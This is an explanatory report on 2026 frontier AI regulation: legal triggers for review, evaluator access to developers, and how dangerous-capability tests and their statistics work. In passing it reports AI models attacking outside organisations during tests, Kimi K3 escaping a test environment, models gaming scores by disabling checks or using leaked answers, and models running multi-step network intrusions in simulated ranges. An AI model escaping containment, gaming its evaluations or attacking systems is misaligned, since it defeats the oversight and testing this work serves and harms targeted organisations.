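The government then lifted the restrictions through informal negotiations (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). Other developers therefore learned little about what would lead to a similar order or what would satisfy the officials who issued it.

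OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. On 26 June, at the government's request, it limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, then released the model broadly on 9 July after more testing. A White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted". That is legally correct, but a company that had just seen the government block a competitor's model might not feel free to refuse such a request.

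The export action also affected regulators abroad. At the start of June, the European Commission had confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. After the American orders, it took months for the EU to test the model, The New Indian Express reports. European regulators' power to demand access can therefore be hard to use if the developer's government forbids the transfer.

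### Who the state laws cover

California, New York and Illinois have passed binding rules for frontier developers. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure.

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its main duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliated companies. New York's RAISE Act originally based coverage on the cost of computing, but legislators later amended it to use thresholds similar to California's.

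Illinois' SB 315 also covers frontier developers and takes much the same approach, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but it adds a requirement to hire independent auditors.

These laws give state officials much weaker powers over a model than the EU Act gives the Commission. But California's covers more of what happens inside the company, because it applies once a developer trains a model, even if the developer never offers it to customers. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, large developers must send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. They give officials information about models that the Chinese filing would not cover, although the developer writes the assessment and chooses what to put in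 the summary.

According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), SB 53 requires the developers it covers to report only serious incidents, such as those that involve deaths or injuries or in which a catastrophic risk materialises. Campaigners want a lower threshold that would clearly cover intrusions like the one at Hugging Face.

### What each trigger misses

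| Legal route | What brings a model in | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| China's filing | Launch of a public service that could influence opinion | Internal models, and new versions under an old entry |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Sale or other release in the EU, with high capability presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Models that are still in development or that a developer uses only internally |
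| Executive Order 14409 | A high score on a classified cyber benchmark, if the developer takes part | Developers that decline, and dangers other than cyberattack |
| US export controls | Access by foreigners | Use by Americans |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Smaller models, and developers with little revenue |

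Computing power is the most convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the resulting model is. A company can train a small model on the answers of a larger one and get much of its ability with far less computing power. According to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms’* (Jackson, 2025), an expert report that Newsom commissioned recommended looking beyond size to evaluations of risk and a model's "downstream footprint". The California Legislature accepted part of this criticism in the findings of SB 53, which acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

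Revenue is an even weaker indicator of danger. Revenue thresholds are meant to spare small firms the paperwork, which is reasonable for a start-up that adapts someone else's model. But a new laboratory with rich investors and no customers could train a frontier model and still fall below the threshold.

Measured capability is closest to what a regulator cares about, but somebody has to test the model before anyone knows whether the rule applies. The American framework leaves that first step to developers who volunteer. The EU partly avoids this problem by combining a computing threshold with the power to designate smaller models, but the Commission still needs a way to notice a dangerous small model.

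A trigger based on product launch fails in the cases that caused the most alarm in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic models attacked outside organisations during tests, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google model did the same to three companies. A regulator that waits for a launch would have had no reason to examine the test environment beforehand. The AI Act's preamble also suggests that a developer hasn't put a model on the market if it uses the model only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A model that only helps engineers build the next model might well fit that description.

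### Borrowed powers or a new statute

Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that governments should stop regulating new technologies with laws written for other purposes and industries. They say the United States builds up "regulatory debt" this way, by analogy with "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that get software out on time but make later changes harder. They want Congress to create an expert agency that can require safety tests and transparency, and that also deals with competition and data protection.

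Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a self-regulatory body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities brokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart criticise this as a quick fix. They argue that FINRA works only because it enforces nearly a century of securities law under a government agency's supervision, and that a copy for AI would have neither the body of law nor the supervision. They make a similar complaint about the state laws, which they see as additions to a regulatory system that doesn't exist.

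A new statute takes time to pass, and models improve in the meantime. Bullock and colleagues warned in 2024 that substantial federal legislation might be years away, and Congress had not passed a law on frontier models by December 2026. Ramzanali and Lenhart concede that any one of the current approaches may be better than nothing.

The June export action gives some support to both sides. Only an existing power could have stopped a model three days after its launch, but the episode also shows why such a power is a poor basis for routine reviews. Developers need to know in advance what triggers a review, what to submit and what result is good enough. Applying existing laws to this new purpose can also be challenged in court. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and Corrigan and Daniels acknowledge that the effect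 on regulators is uncertain. It therefore makes sense to keep existing powers for emergencies while legislators write a proper trigger for reviews into law, as long as those powers don't become an excuse for delay.

The November 2026 elections improved the prospects for a federal AI law, but not by enough to make one likely soon. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, puts the Democrats at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. He thinks an AI bill could reach the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate. Overriding a veto from Trump, who opposes binding rules, would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks narrower measures have a better chance, such as mandatory incident reports to Congress or money for the government's testing centre in a spending bill that the president can't easily reject.

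A federal law could also weaken existing rules. A bipartisan draft from June would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A leaked bill that Anthropic shared with lawmakers would override state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports. Critics doubted that the bill's standard for blocking a dangerous model would ever be met. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

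California may act first. On 18 November, Newsom presented recommendations for a law that would cover models well before launch. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also limit the use of AI to design more advanced AI. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers would have to disclose how much computing they devote to automating their own research. These disclosures would give officials their first regular view of one important internal use of AI.

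The California recommendations include a power to order the immediate shutdown of an AI model if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. California has no such power today, and the recommendations are not binding, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Legislators can introduce bills to enact them from 7 December.

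## Access: what contact with developers gives a tester

Even a regulator with the legal power to examine a model needs the developer's help to do it. The model runs on the developer's computers, the training records are in the developer's files, and the developer's employees know best where the model misbehaves. The conclusions a tester can draw depend on how much of this the tester can reach. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into contact with the model, information about it, and time to study it. They find that outside testers often get little of each.

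### What each level of access reveals

At minimum, a tester can use the public product. This is enough to measure what an ordinary customer can get from the model, including how often it refuses dangerous requests. But the tester can't see what the model could do without its filters, and limits on customer queries may leave too few answers for reliable statistics. If the tester gets access only on release day, the public is already exposed to any danger by the time testing starts. The test accounts that Chinese officials use solve this timing problem but presumably not the others.

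Developers can also give the tester a version of the model that was never trained to refuse, and switch off the filters that screen questions and answers. The tester can then measure what the model would do for someone who had got past its safeguards, but still can't be sure of having seen everything the model can do. Suppose a model gives a working recipe for a toxin an average of once in a thousand attempts at the same question. A tester who asks a hundred times has less than a 10% chance of seeing the recipe, and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance.

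A tester can avoid some of this guesswork if the developer shares the probability the model gave to each possible next word. The tester can then calculate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for the model to produce it.

A tester can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the tester chooses, to learn what someone could turn it into with modest extra work. This matters most when the developer plans to publish the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model themselves. A failed attempt is inconclusive, because someone with better examples or more computing power might have succeeded.

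Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Records of this reasoning help a tester distinguish a refusal or a low-effort attempt from a real lack of ability, but they don't establish whether the written reasoning produced the answer.

With full access to the weights, a tester can watch and alter the signals inside the model as it runs. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such probing uncovered dangerous abilities that questioning the model alone had missed. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let the tester run this analysis remotely.

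Testers can use details about a model's training to decide what to test. For example, if a developer discloses how much of the training data deals with pathogens, the tester can judge whether to spend time on biology. The developer's own test results are useful for comparison, but testers don't always see them. In one evaluation, OpenAI only assured METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own.

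None of this shows a tester how the company behaves. That is the main argument for working on the company's premises, and Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models deceive their developers, makes it in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argues that a test of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model and what staff do after an alarm. An evaluator inside the company can investigate these procedures, but only where the company gives access and as far as time allows.

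### What government testers get

CAISI has access agreements with five American developers. It announced the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, its parent agency.

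Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Such models are enough to measure capability, but the word "frequently" suggests that developers sometimes don't provide them. NIST does not mention fine-tuning, access to weights or interviews with staff. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where evaluators from other agencies can take part. This goes beyond CAISI's original instructions of June 2025, which covered "unclassified evaluations", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*.

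The UK's AISI also relies on agreements with developers, who have given it access to at least some models that the public can't use. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) uses AISI's work on Anthropic's Mythos as independent support for the company's decision to hold the model back, since AISI found that Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. But access doesn't guarantee enough time for testing. In 2025, AISI and Apollo each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

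### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack came out, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman used the phrase "employee-like access". Both companies have since begun to provide a version of this access, but on quite different terms.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six members have office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague working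 on the same risks. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance, and METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Only METR has this much freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic plans an intermediate arrangement in which evaluators would receive more information than SecureBio and could publish without approval.

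OpenAI followed on 16 November with four groups:

- Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's monitoring would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed.
- Transluce, a research nonprofit, will spend six weeks on site reviewing the company's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
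- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will analyse them mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These groups can see much that outsiders normally can't, including source code, training data and copies of models saved partway through training. But each has a defined assignment. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unfavourable.

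Conversations with employees are the most restricted form of access. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that nobody in the programme can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

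Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and the investigations but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right on the published terms. An employee who hears something worrying in a corridor can follow it up, but an Apollo researcher may first have to tell the company under investigation.

### Compared with an inspector

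Inspectors in established industries usually have some combination of the rights to enter premises, read documents, take samples and question staff. The new arrangements cover part of each.

| Right | CAISI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | None announced | Office space and company computers | A team inside the company for four months |
| Documents | Information that developers agree to share | Internal records, except customer data, privileged material and architecture | Code, data and training results for the agreed questions |
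| Samples | Models before release, often with reduced safeguards | Much the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessors use | Selected models, including copies from partway through training |
| Interviews | None announced | Staff can talk as they would to a colleague, outside the excluded topics | Approved staff, though Apollo can suggest others |

In daily practice, METR may see more of Anthropic than a drug inspector sees of a factory. But a drug company that turns an inspector away risks losing the right to sell what it makes at that factory, whereas a developer that turns away CAISI or METR breaks at most an agreement.

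Anthropic compares its programme to banking supervision, in which officials work permanently inside the largest banks. The daily work is similar, but a bank doesn't choose its examiners, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. The scale also differs. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with the internal documents.

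European law lets the Commission demand documents and access to the model from frontier developers, which are two of the four rights. American law offers less. The Defense Production Act lets the government take testimony and inspect a firm's "books, records and properties", but Ball and Frazier explain that Congress meant this power for finding weak points in the country's industrial supply. They think no part of the Act covers forcing a company to hand over a model for vetting.

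### Short, late and partial access

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show they are following the AI Act, 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations. Testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues write that with three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat those that failed. Executive Order 14409 allows at most 30 days, which would roughly match the Code if testers got all of them. Ball and Frazier's proposal for voluntary American testing would give testers less time than the Code, two or three weeks before launch.

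The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how partial access can distort a result. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps in the data.

The two groups praised the access they eventually got, and the problem may have been disorganisation at OpenAI rather than concealment. But a less experienced team might have missed the gaps and relied on the incomplete records. An inspector with a right to documents would also have to notice the gaps, but could then demand the missing records.

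Giving testers more time also creates a problem, because a developer may keep changing the model while they work. Over 20 business days, the version they received can end up very different from the one customers get. A regulator could repeat a small part of the test on the final version, but the developer would have to identify that version and leave it unchanged long enough for the repeat test. If access is voluntary, the developer can decline to do either.

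### Secrets on both sides

Developers have real reasons to limit what testers see. The word probabilities that make testing more accurate also let a skilled analyst work out a model's size and parts of its design. Evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can handle most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and logs of which files an auditor opened.

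Publication is harder, because a company's most valuable secrets can also be evidence about risk. Some existing contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and ten days later it announced the more generous terms for METR. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports and that it usually redacts confidential information.

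Under its terms at OpenAI, Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but readers might still not know how serious the gap is.

Some findings are dangerous to publish. A full transcript of a biology test might contain details about a pathogen, and a report on safeguards might explain how to defeat them. Withholding such passages from the public is sensible, but someone besides the developer has to read them. CAISI can work in classified settings, which gives it an advantage here over most private evaluators.

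The June 2026 pause on CAISI's reports went much further than protecting individual findings. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Unnamed sources said Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who ordered the pause. CAISI continued to test models internally. Some officials saw the order as part of a struggle over who would control model evaluation, in which Cairncross and his allies wanted a greater role for the security agencies.

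Even the existence of the agreements had become sensitive. On 11 May, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported that CAISI's announcement about the three companies had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within a week of being posted. The Journal's sources said the White House had ordered its removal.

Members of Congress began asking about the pause in August, and CAISI was still not publishing its research in early November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said the White House had also recently asked the centre to report to it informally. Critics fear this could let officials soften findings to please the industry, though others think closeness to the president might give the centre more influence.

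CAISI's public reports had compared models' capabilities and performance. Without them, people outside government can't check a developer's claims about a new model against the government's measurements, judge whether CAISI's methods were sound, or tell whether a model went on sale despite a worrying result. Private partners still publish some of the work, as Scale AI did with the DualChem chemistry questions, but these publications don't show what CAISI found in its own pre-release tests.

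### Dependence and its remedies

A tester who needs the developer's permission to return has a reason to soften criticism. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on Hugging Face and said that, apart from confidential details, their edits had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. If careful evaluators with a public reputation feel this pressure, others probably do too.

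Money can create a stronger tie. Anthropic will pay directly for the work of Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it. Goodfire's position is also awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire is said to have refused, which counts in favour of its independence.

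A legal right of access would remove the most direct threat, because a developer couldn't shut out a tester for publishing an unwelcome finding. Ball and Frazier think voluntary testing can work without such a right, because no developer wants to be blamed for a wave of cyberattacks after bypassing the government's tests. That incentive is plausible for a prominent launch but much weaker for a model that a company uses only internally, because the public may never learn that the model exists.

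Publication rules would protect findings from suppression. Anthropic's terms for METR are a reasonable starting point because they define the grounds for redaction in advance and let the evaluator object publicly. The day before Anthropic announced these terms, METR also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments. Publication rules would need to bind governments too, since the White House, not a developer, kept CAISI silent. A law could require a public summary of each evaluation and confine the hazardous or classified parts to an annex for cleared readers.

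The third remedy is to limit movement between testers and developers. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods" among OpenAI's rules. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators who work inside one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it could make evaluators more dependent, because a group that can work with only one developer has more to lose from offending it.

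Governments face the same problem when they hire. In April the White House forced out a new head of CAISI, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his arrival, and some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with the company. A long ban on hiring from developers would avoid such suspicions, but it would also exclude many of the people who know how these models work. Governments would lose less expertise if they kept testers away from the models of companies they had recently left, and made them wait before joining a developer they had just judged.

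## Running a dangerous-capability test

Even when a developer gives testers enough time and a model with its refusals switched off, the testers still have to turn a general fear, such as criminals using the model to shut down a hospital, into tasks they can score. They describe the harm and who might cause it, choose tasks that represent the hard steps in causing it, and measure how well people do on those tasks. Then they get the best performance they can from the model, score repeated runs, and report how uncertain the result is.

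### From a feared harm to a score

Testers need a *risk model*, a theory of how the ability they measure could lead to harm in the real world. It has to specify which attackers they are worried about, because an AI model could be very useful to a gang that will rob any company with weak security, yet add nothing to what a spy agency can already do to steal secrets from one well-guarded laboratory. Writing a good risk model takes people who know why real attacks and weapons programmes succeed or fail. Many of them work for security agencies and can't publish what they know.

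Testers cannot stage a whole catastrophe, so they have to use tasks that represent the steps that usually stop people from causing one. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* uses two kinds of task. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model uses one or two skills to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". In *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks, it has to link dozens of steps, as a real intruder would.

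Such tasks need a specialist in the field to choose them and engineers who can build a realistic network without giving the model a way to reach the internet. Kimi K3 escaped from a test at AISI, even though AISI has far more practice at running such tests than most regulators. In October 2026, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

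A model's score means little until testers know how people do on the same tasks. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the cyber tasks in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and used experts' estimates for the rest. Long tasks are the hardest to time because an expert may need a whole day for each one, and AISI has only a few timings for its six longest. To measure how much a model helps people, testers compare people who use it with similar people who have the internet but no model. Both kinds of baseline require someone who can recruit suitable people and design a fair experiment.

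The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US. It warns against adjusting the instructions or settings on the same questions that produce the final score, which it describes as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The score would then partly measure how well the instructions fit those questions. The guide recommends experimenting on two to five questions, tuning on most of the others, and keeping 20–30% unseen until the end. Elicitation suits machine-learning engineers who have used many models and can tell whether a bad answer comes from confusion or a lack of ability.

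A model can fail a task once and solve it the next time, so testers run each task repeatedly and choose how to summarise the results. The average success rate over all attempts estimates how reliable the model is, while the share of tasks it solves at least once in ten attempts is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve. Another language model often marks the answers, and NAAIMES recommends checking a sample of its marks against human judgement.

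Someone also has to read the transcripts, because a model can score well without having the ability being tested. It can look up the answers online, disable a check it is failing, or find a solution that an engineer left in the test environment.

Finally, the testers report the margin of error, the settings they used, whether safeguards were on, and what they did not try. The margin of error shows which apparent findings may be due to chance. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on one set of AISI's cyber tasks, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the gap was within the margin of error. A statistician can calculate the margin if the testers kept complete records of every run.

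### Why a question bank does not carry over

The Chinese filing standard allows up to 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. Suppose the CAC instead asked 1,000 questions about weapons and allowed no dangerous answers. If a model gives a dangerous answer with probability *p* each time, its chance of passing is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so a pass would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3%.

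A model whose true rate of dangerous answers is 0.1% would pass this test 37% of the time. But someone who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>) of getting at least one dangerous answer. At a rate of 0.3%, the chance would be 95%. To be 95% confident that this chance was below 1%, the regulator would need about 300,000 safe answers in a row.

These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that one attempt doesn't affect the next. Real attackers may do better, because they can learn from their failures and change the wording. They may also do worse, because repeated attempts won't help if the model lacks the information needed to answer.

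The calculation also assumes that the regulator's questions resemble an attacker's, that nobody closes the attacker's account, and that he recognises the right answer. A hacker usually will, because he can see that the break-in worked. A novice with a thousand recipes for a pathogen may not know which one to trust, so the 63% figure fits cyberattack better than biology.

*When Success Rates Mislead*, an article by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, recommends looking at the expected cost of one success. If an attempt costs $1 and one in a thousand works, a success costs $1,000 on average. That wouldn't deter a gang with hundreds of possible targets. The same success rate would be much more reassuring if each attempt took a week in a laboratory.

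### Ten attempts at a simulated network

AISI's cyber range *The Last Ones* measures an ability a regulator would worry about. It simulates an attack on a corporate network of around 20 machines, which takes 32 steps from the first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates a human would need 20 hours. An early version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. A newer version finished it in 6 of 10 runs, according to AISI.

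Ten runs leave a wide margin of error. The table shows an exact 95% interval for each result, which is the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The intervals assume that the runs are independent and equally likely to succeed. The last column shows how much 100 runs would narrow them.

| Share of runs that finish the attack | 95% interval after 10 runs | 95% interval after 100 runs |
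|---|---|---|
| None | 0–31% | 0–4% |
| 30% (the early version) | 7–65% | 21–40% |
| 60% (the newer version) | 26–88% | 50–70% |
| All | 69–100% | 96–100% |

A regulator could conclude from the early version's three successes that this version can take over a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone gives it access. Even if its true success rate were only 7%, an attacker who used it ten times would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

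The regulator could not conclude from these runs alone that the newer version is better. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. AISI has other evidence of improvement, though. The early version could not complete a second range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but the newer version finished it in 3 of 10 runs.

The regulator also couldn't tell how either version would do against a well-defended company, because the range had no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms. Clearing a model would be even harder, because one that failed all ten runs could still have a true success rate as high as 31%.

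More runs would be fairly cheap. AISI allowed each run up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in a later test used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At that price per token, a run on The Last Ones that used all 100 million tokens would cost about $230, and 90 more would cost about $21,000, although another developer's prices could differ a lot. A regulator would probably find it easier to fund the runs than to find people to build the network, keep it working and read 100 very long transcripts.

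The later test used Zero Energy, a network that AISI built with the security company SpecterOps. It has stronger protections than the earlier network and no deliberately planted way in. In early December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. Ten such runs in sequence would take almost 18 days, so a tester with a short period of access would need several copies of the network to do runs at the same time.

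These results partly answer the objection that AISI's earlier network was too easy, but no person or AI responded to the attacks. AISI had also turned off an important Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as warning that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

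### A trial with people in a laboratory

A computer can score an attack on a simulated network, but testing whether a model's advice would help a novice grow cells in a dish requires a trial with people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, with 153 participants who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

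Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They knew the goal of each task but had no instructions for reaching it. The developers' safety classifiers were off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The trial therefore found no sign that the models helped novices complete the tasks, but it was too small to rule out a substantial effect.

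Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group to succeed. They calculated that, with so few successes, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance would require at least 300 people in each group.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. Of the people who had them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those who didn't, although this difference could also be due to chance. More of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that access made success less likely.

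Written tests alone would probably have led a regulator to expect more. AISI reports that models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* went further and claimed that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not do before.

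The trial is consistent with that claim, since novices may get useful help with one procedure and still fail to complete a sequence of them. But it shows how much can go wrong between good advice and a working experiment. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

This kind of evidence is slow and expensive to gather. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or more than 22,000 paid hours in total, and the trial also needed staff, equipment and a laboratory. The trial would not have fitted into the 30 days of access that the American framework allows.

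The trial also went out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 while it was still running, and by the time the results appeared in February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. A drug stays the same during its trials and for years afterwards, so regulators can wait for the results. For AI models, an occasional trial would probably be more useful for interpreting scores on cheaper tests than for deciding on each release.

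### When a result misleads

A low score sets only a lower limit on what a model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with token budgets ten to a thousand times larger than usual. On several benchmarks, including ones for cybersecurity and mathematics, scores kept rising well beyond the usual budget. Newer models generally made better use of the large budgets. A regulator that kept the same small budget every year could therefore underestimate each new model by a wider margin.

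McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the regulator should treat that score as a minimum. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size costs more than the last. These tests are still inexpensive, averaging around $10 per run with a limit of 50 million tokens, according to AISI. Even a large budget leaves some uncertainty about what a model can do, because an attacker might find better tools or instructions than the testers did.

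Tests can also become too easy. AISI's shorter cyber tasks take an expert up to about 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability. METR has a similar problem with software tasks, and in May 2026 it said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

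Testers respond by building harder tests. The FrontierCyber set in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* can still measure improvement, since GPT-6 Astra solved only 86 of its 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But newer models soon solve the harder tests too. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, and by December other models had solved its much harder successor.

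A model that solves every task in a test has clearly crossed the regulator's limit if that limit is below the test's maximum score. The maximum is more of a problem when officials must decide whether a new model is much more dangerous than one already on sale.

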